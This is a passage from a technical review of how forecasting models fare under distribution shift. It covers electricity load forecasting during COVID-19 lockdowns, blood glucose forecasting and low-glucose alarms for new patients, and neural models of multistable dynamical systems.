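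Including past load as an input corrects part of the error, because yesterday's load already reflects the lockdown. But the model has also learned how load changes from one day to the next. Suppose demand normally rises from 50 gigawatts (GW) on Sunday to 60 GW on Monday, and the model has learned to multiply Sunday's load by 1.2. If load in lockdown is 45 GW on Sunday and 48 GW on Monday, the model forecasts 54 GW for Monday, which is 12.5% too high. For a model with no information about the lockdown, this change in the relationship between Sunday's and Monday's load is concept drift.

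### Errors before and during lockdown

Load studies usually report the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which divides each error by the actual load. If load falls by 10% and the errors in megawatts stay the same, MAPE rises by 11%. The increases in MAPE in 2020 were much larger.

The most direct comparison of neural and other models comes from New York City. Ruan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems*, gave a neural network, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and a support vector machine the same weather, calendar and past-load inputs. They compared day-ahead errors from 1 January to 21 March 2020 with errors from then until 30 June. The last two columns show the lockdown error after two remedies.

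| Model | Neural? | Before | Lockdown | Updated on new data | With mobility data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Yes | 3.10% | 8.63% | 8.73% | 5.25% |
| Random forest | No | 2.84% | 8.20% | 8.20% | 6.15% |
| Support vector machine | No | 4.54% | 10.79% | 10.69% | 6.84% |

Degradation was 178% for the neural network, 189% for the random forest and 138% for the support vector machine, so the neural network was not unusually fragile here. None of the three models could have learned from earlier data how a lockdown affects demand.

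Pelekis, Schoinas and colleagues (2023), in *In Search of Deep Learning Architectures for Load Forecasting*, compared three neural architectures for forecasting Portugal's national load: N-BEATS, an LSTM and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which slides filters along the series. In 2019, a normal year, the best versions had mean absolute percentage errors of 2.00%, 2.09% and 2.24% respectively, compared with 3.33% for a baseline that matches patterns in past load. They then retrained the three networks on data up to 2018, chose settings on 2019 and tested on 2020. The 2020 errors, which they published only as a chart, rose in spring and summer. In spring, N-BEATS and the LSTM lost much more accuracy than the TCN.

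N-BEATS received only the last ten days of load in this study, with no calendar inputs. Ten days of load are enough to infer the day of the week, so a network can depend on the weekly routine without being given the day. Pelekis and colleagues suggest that the TCN was more stable because it had fitted normal years less closely. That is possible, but a difference of 0.24 percentage points in 2019 is weak evidence for it, and the comparison covers only one country and one version of each architecture.

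Grid operators' own forecasts were also inaccurate, even after a month of manual adjustments. In California, the over-forecast rose from 1.28% in April 2019 to 5.39% in April 2020, according to Chen and colleagues. German forecasts went from 3.51% too low to 2.49% too high. Germany's error therefore became smaller, although Chen and colleagues describe the errors as significantly larger in 2020 in both places. The German forecasts still shifted 6 percentage points toward over-forecasting, compared with about 4 in California, so their earlier tendency to be too low may have hidden the effect of the lockdown.

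The forecasts were consistently too high, including those from Chen and colleagues' own networks without data on people's movements. If demand had only become more erratic, the forecasts should have been too high about as often as too low. A consistent error in one direction means that the model is wrong, and a better model could remove it.

### Updating the French model

Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, tested several ways of adapting load forecasts to the lockdown. They used generalized additive models, which are not neural and add up separate smooth curves for temperature, time of year and other inputs. France's main electricity supplier used this type of model as its lead forecasting tool. Obst and colleagues trained a separate model for each half-hour of the day on data from 2012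 to August 2019.

The first remedy keeps the learned curves and changes only how much each one counts. Let f(x) be the vector of curve values for a given day and θ the vector of their weights:

y(t) = θ(t)ᵀ f(x(t)) + ε(t)

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + η(t)

Here ε is noise in the load and η is a random daily change in the weights. A Kalman filter estimates the weights from the forecast errors. After each day it computes

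θ̂(t+1) = θ̂(t) + K(t) [y(t) − θ̂(t)ᵀ f(x(t))], where K = P f ÷ (fᵀ P f + σ²)

The term in square brackets is the latest forecast error, P measures the uncertainty in the weights, and σ² is the variance of the noise. When P is small, the filter treats an error mostly as noise and barely changes the weights. This works well in normal times, but in a lockdown the weights adapt far too slowly. Obst and colleagues therefore added a large amount to P at the start of the lockdown, a step they call a break.

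If there is a single curve with a value of 1, the noise variance is 1 and P = 0.01, an error of 4 changes the weight by only 0.04. If the break adds 1 to P, the same error changes the weight by 2. As data accumulate, the filter goes back to making smaller adjustments for an error of the same size.

The second remedy, fine-tuning, starts from the old coefficients of the whole model and takes 50 to 100 gradient steps on the data collected since the lockdown began. The third uses the fact that Italy locked down a week before France:

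1. Fit a similar model to Italian data from 2015 to 2019.
2. Fine-tune it on Italian data from 28 February onward, and record how much each coefficient changes.
3. Multiply these changes by the ratio of French to Italian load, and add them to the French coefficients.

This gives France an adjusted model on the first day of its lockdown, before any French lockdown data exist. The table shows the MAPE of each method in three periods.

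| Method | 1 Sept–15 March | 16 March–15 April | 16 April–7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed additive model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter without a break | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter with a break | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Fine-tuning on French data | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Changes from Italy only | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Changes from Italy, then French fine-tuning | – | 2.81% | 1.72% |
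| Every day treated as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Weighted combination of methods | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The Italian data helped most at the start. On the first two days, the adjusted model had an RMSE of 1,984 MW, compared with 3,005 MW for the fixed model and 2,674 MW for the Kalman filter with a break. The adjusted model later became less accurate than the fixed model because Italian demand recovered sooner than French demand. Treating every day as a Saturday gave poor forecasts on its own, but they were too low while the other methods' forecasts were too high, so adding it to the combination cut the first month's error from 3.01% to 2.54%.

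These results suggest that the fixed model lost accuracy because its parameters were outdated. The Kalman filter used the same input variables and curves as the fixed model, yet it removed most of the extra error. The fixed model's MAPE rose by 3.44 percentage points in the first month, and the filter with a break avoided 2.10 of them. From mid-April to June, it avoided 1.50 points of a 1.73-point rise. Its RMSE in that later period was 854 MW, lower than the fixed model's 1,085 MW before the lockdown, although milder weather may have helped. French demand had therefore not become much harder to forecast by then.

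Fine-tuning shows which parameters had become outdated. For the evening half-hour that Obst and colleagues examined, only the coefficients on past load changed much. The one linking Monday's load to Sunday's fell the most, and the one linking Saturday's to Friday's rose, because every day now resembled a Saturday. The fall in the Monday coefficient corresponds to the Sunday-to-Monday error described above.

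Obst and colleagues used observed temperatures, whereas an operator would have only temperature forecasts, so all their errors are somewhat lower than an operator's would be. They also had the advantage of knowing when to add the break. Without the break, the same filter had an error of 3.66% in the first month, about a third higher than with it.

### Mobility data as a missing input

Fine-tuning barely changed the accuracy of the New York forecasts. These began on 21 March, two weeks after the state of emergency, so the models probably had very little lockdown data to learn from. Ruan and colleagues instead added a linear correction based on the previous day's mobility data, which measure people's movements from the locations of their phones. They fitted the correction to each model's errors during the pandemic, and it cut the neural network's MAPE from 8.63% to 5.25%.

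Part of this gain may have little to do with mobility. A correction based on electricity prices also cut the neural network's error, to 6.22%, and one based on COVID-19 cases cut it to 7.34%. When a model consistently forecasts too much demand, any correction fitted to its lockdown errors can remove some of that bias. Ruan and colleagues did not test a constant correction, which would have shown how much of the gain came from removing the bias alone.

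Chen and colleagues provide a better test. They trained neural networks for 12 regions of the United States and Europe and tested them on the first half of May 2020. The following figures are simple averages of the regional MAPEs:

- A network trained on 2018 and 2019 had an error of 11.4%.
- A network with the same architecture, trained on data from 15 February to 30 April 2020, had 11.3%. It was worse than the old network in seven of the 12 regions.
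- Adding mobility data from Apple and Google to the retrained network cut the error to 5.4%.
- Training networks for several regions together, so that they shared their first three layers, cut it further to 3.1%.

The networks retrained with and without mobility data used the same dates, so the mobility data explains most of the difference between 11.3% and 5.4%. This supports the view that the models lacked an input. The old network was also more accurate on weekends than on weekdays, as expected if the lockdown mainly changed working days. Sharing layers helped because ten weeks of data from one region are too few to train a large network. Without sharing, the retrained networks did much better in the first test week than in the second, which suggests overfitting.

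However, Chen and colleagues' old network was a weak baseline. Its error in France was 22.7%, while Obst and colleagues' additive model, which used no mobility data and was not updated, had an error of 3.12% from mid-April to early June. Even the best network with mobility data had an error of 4.1%. The test periods differ, and Obst and colleagues had the advantage of observed temperatures, but this is unlikely to explain a sevenfold gap. The reported gain, an error almost four times lower on average, therefore overstates how much mobility data would have improved a good operational model.

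A missing input and outdated parameters are compatible explanations, because a model that lacks the input has to learn the new relation between calendar and load from recent data. The French model learned it quickly because the filter had only about ten weights to adjust, while a network with hundreds of units per layer had far more to relearn from a similar amount of data.

### Continual learning in Melbourne

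Neural networks can also keep learning while in use, which is called online learning. Prabowo, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Out-of-Distribution Electricity Load Forecasting during COVID-19*, tested this on 13 groups of buildings in Melbourne, which had two long lockdowns in 2020. They trained each model on the first three months of data. Some then stayed fixed, while others took one gradient step for each new hourly reading.

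Online learning can overwrite knowledge that may become useful again, and continual learning is designed to prevent this. FSNet, the continual-learning network in the study, adjusts each layer according to recent gradients and stores earlier adjustments, which it can reuse when a pattern returns. The table shows the mean absolute error in kilowatt-hours for building complex 8, the one that Prabowo and colleagues report in full. The model versions in the table use no temperature or mobility data.

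| Model | Updates | Before | First lockdown | Between lockdowns | Second lockdown | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | None | 18.0 | 180.3 | 220.8 | 171.1 | 125.3 |
| LSTM | Hourly | 11.4 | 21.4 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 13.5 |
| N-BEATS | None | 11.7 | 87.4 | 107.0 | 83.1 | 61.6 |
| N-BEATS | Hourly | 7.9 | 15.7 | 18.1 | 16.5 | 13.8 |
| FSNet | Hourly, with memory | 5.8 | 13.6 | 14.4 | 11.8 | 9.1 |
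| Repeat last week | – | 45.3 | 57.2 | 38.3 | 32.9 | 53.2 |

Hourly updates cut N-BEATS's error in the first lockdown by 82%, with no change in architecture or inputs. The fixed networks did worse than repeating last week's load in every period after the first lockdown began. These results are strong evidence that the fixed parameters were outdated, but the lockdown was probably not the only reason. The fixed networks had trained only on data from January to March 2018, two years earlier and in a single season. Their errors were highest between the lockdowns, in the Melbourne winter. A utility that had trained on several years of data would have started from a much better model.

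FSNet was the most accurate model in 12 of the 13 complexes. Prabowo and colleagues attribute this to continual learning, but FSNet's architecture also differs from those of the LSTM and N-BEATS, and it was already more accurate before the first lockdown. Testing FSNet without its memory would show how much the memory contributes.

FSNet's error was highest before the lockdowns in nine of the 13 complexes. In complex 4, for example, it fell from 16.0 to 9.5 in the first lockdown. Prabowo and colleagues conclude that lockdown periods were easier to forecast because load varied less. Lower load can also reduce errors measured in kilowatt-hours, and FSNet was still learning from a short history before the lockdowns. Even so, the result suggests that lockdown load was not inherently unpredictable.

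Mobility data added less here than in the American and European regions. Counts from 42 pedestrian sensors improved the best model in five of the 13 complexes, usually by 3% to 23%. They had also helped in those five before the lockdowns, by 3% to 19%. A network that updates every hour soon adjusts to an emptied building from the load data alone, so the pedestrian counts add less.

### Holidays as a milder shift

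A public holiday resembles a one-day lockdown, but it is scheduled and recurs every year. Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) include a task on forecasting Australian electricity demand in *WOODS*, a benchmark of ten time-series tasks for deep learning. They divide the data into 13 groups by month and holiday, and the goal is to forecast well in all of them. RMSE was 71% higher in the test they call out-of-distribution (397) than in-distribution (232).

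Unlike in the lockdown studies, every group in this test also appears in the training data. Holidays are rare, however, so a network can predict them poorly and still have a low average error. The best method designed for distribution shift reduced RMSE only from 397 to 394, and two others raised it to 409 and 415. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues treat the gap as an upper limit on possible improvement, since some days may be harder for any model to predict.

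Explicit holiday inputs can make forecasts much more accurate where holidays affect demand. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (Zimmermann and Ziel, 2024) presents forecasts up to a year ahead for 24 European countries. Removing the holiday inputs from the model raised its error by 16% in Germany but by only 1% in France. An operator can add such inputs in advance because past holidays show their effect, but in March 2020 there was no earlier lockdown to learn from.

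### Recovery and later shocks

A model that adapts to a lockdown can be wrong again when the lockdown ends. Ruan and colleagues estimate that peak demand in seven US electricity markets averaged 8% below normal in April and May 2020 but only 3% below in June. Zimmermann and Ziel show the error that results from assuming such a drop will last. Their model tracks the general level of demand and carries the latest level forward for a year, so its forecasts from spring 2020 extended the lockdown's low demand far beyond its end.

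Removing this component cut the average French error from 3.76 to 3.53 GW over the whole study, but raised the German error from 2.32 to 2.40 GW. A version given the actual lockdown dates had errors of 3.60 GW in France and 2.29 GW in Germany. No forecaster could have used that version at the time, because it requires the dates of future lockdowns.

Inputs added for one crisis can also lose their value. Ghanavati and Mosallaei (2026), in *Short-Term Electricity Demand Forecasting for New England*, trained models on data from February 2020 to March 2022 and tested them from August 2022 to February 2023. Their best model used decision trees, and removing COVID-19 cases and deaths from its inputs lowered its test RMSE by 1.7%. A change this small over 165 days could be due to chance, but it suggests the inputs were no longer useful. An LSTM and a Transformer had more than 2.5 times the tree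 model's error. Because the models had only 770 days of training data, this gap is better evidence about small datasets than about distribution shift.

Later demand shocks had other causes. *Forecasting time series with constraints* (2025) treats the change in French demand during the energy crisis of winter 2022–23 as a structural break and updates its model as new data arrive. In Alberta, wildfires in May 2023 cut load by 5.2% in the northwest and 4.0% in the central region, according to *Globalization for Scalable Short-term Load Forecasting* (2025). A lockdown indicator would not have helped in either case. Updating a model on recent load does not require knowing the cause in advance, but it can begin only after the first forecasts have failed.

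## Blood glucose forecasts for patients outside the training data

A glucose forecaster faces a shift between people whenever someone new starts using it, unlike the shift over time that a lockdown causes. In Sergazinov and colleagues' GlucoBench benchmark, moving to new patients raised the error of ARIMA and linear regression more than that of most neural networks. The opposite happened with city traffic, where simple models lost less accuracy than complex ones. In larger tests from 2026, both kinds of model lost almost no accuracy on new patients, but the tests also showed that a model with a low average error can still fail to warn of low glucose.

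### The forecasting task and differences between patients

A continuous glucose monitor is a wearable sensor that estimates blood glucose, usually every five minutes, in milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL). Readings below 70 count as low (hypoglycemia) and readings above 180 as high. A forecaster typically takes several hours of readings and predicts the next 30 to 60 minutes. An early warning of low glucose gives a patient time to eat, and some automated insulin pumps use forecasts to set doses. Severe hypoglycemia can cause seizures or death, so errors in the low range matter most.

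The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Glucose Prediction and Glycemic Management in Diabetes* attributes differences between patients to insulin sensitivity, treatment, diet, physical activity and how much their glucose normally varies. If a new patient differs from the training patients only in having wider glucose swings, that is covariate shift, whereas a stronger response to insulin is concept drift.

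### Error on new patients in GlucoBench

Sergazinov and colleagues used five public datasets, each with between 5 and 201 people after cleaning. These people had type 1 diabetes, type 2 diabetes or no diabetes. The in-distribution test covers 16 hours of later readings from each training patient, and the out-of-distribution test covers the held-out 10% of patients. All models forecast one hour ahead. The researchers repeated the experiment on two random splits of the patients and trained each network ten times per split.

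The table gives each model's MAE on new patients divided by its MAE on training patients, so 1.19 means the error is 19% higher on new patients. The datasets are named after their lead authors, and the number in brackets is roughly how many new patients each split contains. The first two models are the simple baselines, the next five are neural networks, and XGBoost combines many decision trees.

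| Model | Broll (1) | Dubosson (1) | Hall (6) | Weinstock (19) | Colás (20) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 1.12 | 1.32 | 0.95 | 1.19 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Linear regression | 1.01 | 1.19 | 1.05 | 1.14 | 1.01 | 1.08 |
| Gluformer | 1.18 | 1.07 | 1.05 | 1.13 | 0.85 | 1.06 |
| NHiTS | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.01 | 1.09 | 0.96 | 1.03 |
| Latent ODE | 1.06 | 0.85 | 1.08 | 1.11 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| TFT | 0.92 | 0.94 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
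| Transformer | 0.93 | 0.92 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| XGBoost | 0.76 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

Error rose in 25 of the 40 comparisons. The average ratio was 1.01 for the five networks, compared with 1.12 for ARIMA and 1.08 for linear regression. The higher ratios for the two simpler models are surprising, because a model with few parameters has less room to fit the peculiarities of its training patients and should transfer better. The city traffic networks lost accuracy through components tied to individual sensors. The glucose networks in the table have no such component, because they apply the same weights to every patient.

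### Whether deep models really transfer better

Sergazinov and colleagues attribute the networks' better ratios to their ability to "capture and recall more patterns from the data". But XGBoost, which is not a deep model, has the best average ratio. This ability also doesn't explain why the Transformer was more accurate on new patients than on its training patients in three of the datasets.

Much of the apparent advantage comes from the ratio's denominator, the error on patients in the training data. On the Dubosson data, the Transformer's MAE fell from 14.04 mg/dL on those patients to 12.98 on new ones, while linear regression's rose from 9.97 to 11.90. Linear regression has the worse ratio but was still more accurate on new patients. It beat all five networks on new patients in the Broll, Dubosson and Colás datasets, and on the Hall data it was within 0.01 mg/dL of the best network. The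 Broll and Dubosson ratios also depend on a single new patient per split, so they are weak evidence about any model.

The Weinstock data, from 192 people with type 1 diabetes, provide stronger evidence for deep models. ARIMA and the Transformer were almost equally accurate on training patients, with MAEs of 11.25 and 11.22. On new patients, their MAEs rose to 13.34 and 11.91. Four of the five networks also beat linear regression on new patients, although Gluformer had the highest error of all eight models. The size of the deep models' advantage is uncertain because the results come from only two splits.

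Even on the Weinstock data, the error may rise for reasons other than the patients being new. Each in-distribution test covers 16 hours, while the new patients' records run for days, so the two tests can contain different proportions of day and night. Sergazinov and colleagues found that daytime glucose is harder to forecast because people eat and exercise. Forecasters also usually fit ARIMA to one series at a time, which leaves no training population for new patients to differ from. If that was the procedure here, ARIMA's 19% rise in error measures how much harder the new records were. A forecast that repeats the last value could settle the question, but GlucoBench doesn't include one.

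A simple model such as linear regression can become much less accurate on new patients when it receives more inputs. The Dubosson dataset includes heart rate, blood pressure and insulin doses. With these inputs, linear regression had an MAE of 10.03 on training patients and 67,549 on new ones, although the benchmark only accepts readings between 20 and 400 mg/dL. Nearly all of this error seems to come from one of the two splits. A linear model multiplies an unfamiliar input by a fixed coefficient, however extreme the result, and six training patients are too few to estimate the coefficients well. XGBoost can't extrapolate in this way because its trees return values learned from the training data. Its error on new patients was 15.46 with the same inputs.

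### Larger tests in 2026

*MetaboNet-Bench* (Jeffries, Wolff and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing baseline. It combines public type 1 diabetes datasets and includes only insulin-pump users with insulin and carbohydrate records, at most about 1,200 people. Roughly 10% of them appear only in the test set. For another 10%, the first half of each person's record is in the training set and the second half is in the test set. The table shows RMSE in mg/dL for forecasts 30 minutes ahead, and the last two columns divide it by the error of repeating the last reading.

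| Model | Known patients | New patients | Rise | Relative error, known | Relative error, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GluForecast (Transformer) | 19.70 | 20.06 | 1.8% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| LSTM | 19.82 | 20.16 | 1.7% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 20.59 | 20.95 | 1.7% | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Ridge (linear regression) | 21.74 | 22.16 | 1.9% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Repeat last reading | 25.94 | 26.42 | 1.9% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

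Repeating the last reading involves no training, so the 1.9% rise in its error can only mean that the new patients' glucose was slightly harder to forecast. The trained models' errors rose by about the same amount, so the patients being new caused no measurable loss of accuracy. The paper's main text suggests that the models did slightly better on known patients because the two groups differ in how variable their glucose is. This is more plausible than the explanation in a figure caption, which is that the known patients were in the training data.

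The linear model's error is about 10% higher than GluForecast's on both known and new patients. With this much data, the best networks are more accurate than the linear model, but their advantage is no larger on new patients. These results do not support the claim that deep models generalize better.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with a different method in *Evaluating Time-Series Foundation Models and Multimodal Dietary Context for CGM Forecasting*. They held out 20% of the people in each of eight datasets and compared zero-shot pretrained forecasters with the same models fine-tuned on the remaining people. In one setting, fine-tuning cut the RMSE of the small model Chronos-Bolt-Tiny by 17.2% on later data from the training patients and by 18.4% on new patients. Across all models and settings, the two gains were usually within one percentage point of each other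 and never more than 2.6 points apart. If having a patient's earlier data in the training set had made that patient's forecasts more accurate, the gains for training patients should have been clearly larger.

Simple models also remain competitive. In Zhang and colleagues' in-distribution test, the accuracy of Elastic Net, a form of linear regression, was within 5% of the best model's at every horizon up to two hours when the models had 24 hours of context.

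Neither study tests a large shift, because the new patients come from the same datasets as the training patients, and so from much the same trials and devices. When the training set is large, a random sample of new people from one trial closely resembles the rest of that trial, although Sergazinov and colleagues assume that each patient has a distinct distribution.

Individual differences may matter more when a model is trained on few people. *Time-Aware Multimodal Sensor Fusion for Blood Glucose Forecasting in Non-Diabetic Adults* trains a network on 11 healthy adults and tests it on a twelfth, rotating through all 12. The average RMSE at 90 minutes was 18.54, 30% higher than the 14.26 of personalized models. This comparison combines the effect of having few training subjects with the benefit of fitting a model to one person. The models in *MetaboNet-Bench* do not make special use of a known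 patient's history, so their results do not rule out a large benefit from personalization.

### Warnings of low glucose

Low glucose readings, like holidays in electricity demand data, are too rare to affect a model's average error much. Jeffries and colleagues found that, for forecasts 30 minutes ahead, extending a straight line from the last 15 minutes of readings beat every trained model in the lowest glucose range. Over all readings, this method was less accurate than GluForecast, with an RMSE of 30.60 compared with 19.95.

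The comparison is weaker evidence against GluForecast than it seems, because it includes only the moments when glucose turned out to be low. That favors any method that often forecasts low values, since it leaves out false alarms, which a fair test of warnings has to count. Linear extrapolation also put 2.59% of its forecasts in the more dangerous zones of a clinical error chart, compared with 0.53% for GluForecast.

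Namazi and Shakeri (2026), in *From Prediction to Practice*, run such a test on data from four clinical trials of automated insulin delivery. For each model, they choose an alarm cutoff that gives about two false alarms per patient per day on validation patients. They measure recall, the share of low-glucose episodes that the alarm preceded by at least 15 minutes. Every test patient is new and there is no matching test on training patients, so the results measure performance on new patients but not how much accuracy the models lose because of the shift.

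The model with the lowest average error did not always catch the most episodes. In the IOBP2 trial, a recurrent network (GRU) had an RMSE of 24.1 at 60 minutes and caught 79.3% of episodes. DLinear, a simple linear model, had a higher RMSE of 26.4 but caught 85.5%. In PEDAP, a trial with children aged two to five, the GRU had the lower RMSE and caught more episodes than DLinear, but it still missed half of them.

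Warnings were least reliable soon after a bolus, a single dose of insulin taken for a meal or to correct a high reading. Averaged over eight models and four trials, recall was 49.5% for episodes that began within 30 minutes of a bolus and 67.6% for the others. Recall was lower after a bolus in all 32 model-trial pairs, and the difference was statistically significant at the 95% level in 19. Part of this gap may be unavoidable. If an episode begins ten minutes after a bolus, a 15-minute warning has to come before the bolus, when the model has no record of it.

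The alarm cutoffs also transferred imperfectly between patients. In the DCLP3 trial, cutoffs set to give two false alarms a day on the validation patients gave between 2.48 and 2.78 a day on the test patients. Even the forecast that repeats the last reading gave 2.48. The validation group had only 11 people, so chance may explain the excess, but a clinic that set its alarms using a small group would run the same risk.

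### Changed insulin plans

In a second experiment, Namazi and Shakeri did isolate a shift. They used a simulator of adults with type 1 diabetes to create pairs of episodes with the same virtual patient, history and future meals. Only the planned insulin differed, and the models received this plan as an input. When the simulated pump changed its continuous background insulin, six of the seven trained models predicted the wrong direction for the glucose change four hours later in more than 90% of cases. The seventh, DLinear, cannot use insulin inputs in its glucose forecast.

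The likely reason is that an automated pump controlled the insulin in the training data. The pump delivers more insulin when glucose is high or rising, so background insulin had a correlation of 0.45 with later glucose. When the experimenters set the insulin themselves, the correlation was −0.93. The planned insulin in the training data probably also carried information about meals missing from the models' inputs, since the pump was reacting to the meals' effects. When someone other than the pump chooses the plan, it no longer carries that information, which is another case of concept drift.

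Even a simple model, ARIMAX (ARIMA with insulin inputs), was wrong about background insulin in 95% of cases. It predicted the direction correctly for 86% of added boluses but picked the best available dose in only 6% of episodes. Namazi and Shakeri caution that their scoring may favor large doses because it stops after four hours and doesn't count low glucose that occurs later.

An ordinary test on new patients would not reveal the reversed insulin effect. Those patients use the same kind of pump controller as the training patients, so the misleading correlation holds and the forecasts still look accurate.

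## Dynamical systems with more than one long-run behavior

Göring and colleagues proved that a flexible model of a physical system with more than one long-run behavior can fit all the data from one operating condition and still be wrong about the others. As with the reversed insulin effect, an ordinary held-out test would not reveal the error. All three types of neural model they tested failed in this way, but one of those types succeeded when Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025), in *Learning Beyond Experience*, trained it on a wider range of starting states.

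### A ball in two valleys

A dynamical system consists of a state and a rule for how that state changes. Its state space is the set of all possible states. For a ball rolling through a landscape, the state is its position x and its velocity v. Göring and colleagues use the Duffing system, which describes a ball in a landscape with two valleys:

dx/dt = v

dv/dt = −0.5v + x − 0.1x³

The term −0.5v is friction, and the other two terms are the push from the slope. The landscape's height at x is −x²/2 + x⁴/40, with a hilltop at x = 0 and valley floors at x = ±3.16. Unless the ball stops exactly on the hilltop, friction eventually brings it to rest on one of the valley floors.

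Each valley floor is an attractor, a set of states that the system approaches and then stays in. In other systems, an attractor can be a repeating cycle or a chaotic pattern. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting states that lead to it. Which basin the ball starts in depends on its speed as well as its position, because a fast ball can start on the right, roll over the hill and stop on the left. A system with two or more attractors is multistable.

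The same equations apply everywhere, so moving from one basin to the other is a covariate shift.

### What data from one basin leave open

Suppose that every training trajectory ends in the left valley. Let z = (x, v) be the state and f the true rule. It is easy to construct a different rule g that fits these data equally well:

g(z) = f(z) + Λ(z) [s(z) − f(z)]

Here Λ is a smooth function that equals 1 in a small region of the right basin and drops to 0 just outside it, and s is a rule with a resting point inside that region. In the left basin Λ is 0, so g and f are identical there, and no amount of data from that basin can distinguish them. In the small region g equals s, so a ball there can stop halfway up a slope where a real ball would keep rolling. Each position of this false resting point gives a different g, so there are infinitely many such rules.

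Within one basin, every starting state leads to the same attractor. A new trajectory therefore has the same long-run statistics as the training trajectories, even if the attractor is chaotic. Göring and colleagues conclude that forecasting from a new start in the same basin amounts to in-distribution generalization. This holds for the long-run behavior, but not necessarily for the path toward it. A model trained on data from only part of a basin can also be wrong in the rest of it.

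### When one basin is enough

Göring and colleagues measure error over starting states from the whole state space, in two ways:

- The statistical error compares how much time the true and modeled trajectories spend in each part of the state space. It uses a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.
- The topological error is the share of starting states from which the model reaches the wrong long-run behavior. To count as correct, the modeled attractor must be in about the right place. Its Lyapunov exponents, the rates at which nearby trajectories separate or converge, must have the right signs, and the largest must be within 25% of the true value.

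A model that misses an attractor provably has an error proportional to the size of that attractor's basin. The ball's two basins are mirror images, so a model that always sends the ball to the left has a topological error of 0.5. If the same model were tested only in the left basin, its error would be 0.

A forecasting problem is "strictly learnable" if every model in the chosen class with zero error on the training basins also has zero error on the unseen basins. If the class contains all smooth rules, it contains g, so the problem is not strictly learnable. The theorem assumes that trajectories in the unseen basin do not pass through every part of it, as is the case for a ball that comes to rest.

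The result is different for SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), which builds the rule from a library of terms that the researcher lists in advance. For the ball, these might be 1, x, v, x², xv, v² and x³. SINDy fits a weight for each term and sets most weights to zero. One trajectory from one basin is enough to recover the whole system under two conditions:

1. The library contains all the terms in the true equations.
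2. No weighted sum of the library terms equals zero along the whole trajectory, apart from the sum in which all weights are zero.

If two different sets of weights both reproduced the trajectory exactly, subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum that is zero along the whole trajectory. The second condition rules this out, so only the true weights fit, and they are correct in every basin. The false rule g is ruled out because a polynomial cannot match the true rule throughout the left basin and differ from it elsewhere.

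A trajectory that follows the circle x² + v² = 1 breaks the second condition. Adding any multiple of x² + v² − 1 to the equations has no effect on the circle but changes the forecasts everywhere else. Researchers can check for this problem before trusting the result, and can sometimes fix it by removing terms from the library.

The first condition is harder to satisfy. Near the left valley floor, the push from the slope is approximately −2(x + 3.16), like a spring's. A library without x³ can therefore fit small movements there very well, but a spring has only one resting point. When Göring and colleagues left out the cubic term, SINDy's rule was at best correct near the training data.

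### Three neural models trained on one basin

The theorem shows that wrong models exist, but not that training will find one. Göring and colleagues therefore trained three types of neural model on four trajectories from one Duffing basin, 50 times each:

- a reservoir computer, which feeds the data into a fixed random recurrent network and trains only a linear output layer
- a neural ODE, in which a network gives the rate of change and a numerical solver computes the trajectory
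- a small recurrent network made of piecewise-linear functions

All three reproduced the training trajectories but failed to generalize to the other basin. When trained on both basins, they had statistical errors of only 0.0027, 0.0021 and 0.0014 respectively, so they could represent both. More data from one basin made no difference for the recurrent network. All three also failed on a system with two chaotic attractors, while SINDy recovered both attractors when given the right terms.

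In a second experiment, Göring and colleagues took 20 recurrent networks that already modeled both basins correctly and continued training them on data from only one. The statistical error in the other basin rose about 20-fold, while the error in the training basin stayed much the same. Training on one basin can therefore destroy a correct model of the other, as well as fail to produce one.

The shape of the loss helps explain this. The loss around a correct solution was flat in about 182 of 504 directions in parameter space when the training data came from both basins, and in about 311 when it came from only one. Parameters can drift along the extra flat directions without increasing the training error. The initial weights also matter. Untrained networks with the small initial weights that researchers normally use had a single resting point, and larger initial weights made the networks almost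 impossible to train.

### Reservoir computers that found the second valley

Norton and colleagues trained a reservoir computer with 75 nodes on ten trajectories from one basin of the Duffing system. For each test trajectory, they gave it the first ten observations and it forecast the rest. It located the attractor it had not seen in training, and only one of 36 sampled forecasts from both basins ended at the wrong attractor.

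How well reservoir computers trained on one basin predicted the final valley depended on the range of starting states. When positions and velocities ranged from at least −7 to 7, they were as reliable as those trained on both basins. With a range of only −4 to 4, the model missed the second attractor, and many of its forecasts settled at a false one near x = 1.11.

Wide starts probably help because they give the ball enough energy to cross between the valleys. Under the system's equations, a ball released at rest at x = 10 starts at a height of 200, far above the hilltop at height 0, and crosses the hill at least twice before it settles. Training data from the left basin therefore include fast passes through the right valley, which contain information about its slopes, but no states of a ball moving slowly there.

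This may also explain much of the conflict with the earlier failure. Göring and colleagues evaluated their models over an area of 40 in the state space, while Norton and colleagues' widest square has an area of 400. The square in which their own reservoir computer failed has an area of 64. Unlike Norton and colleagues, Göring and colleagues also gave the reservoir computer a single observation at the start of each forecast and trained it without a penalty on large weights. Norton and colleagues suggest that such a penalty favors simple rules, which often remain correct outside the training data, but they did not test this explanation.

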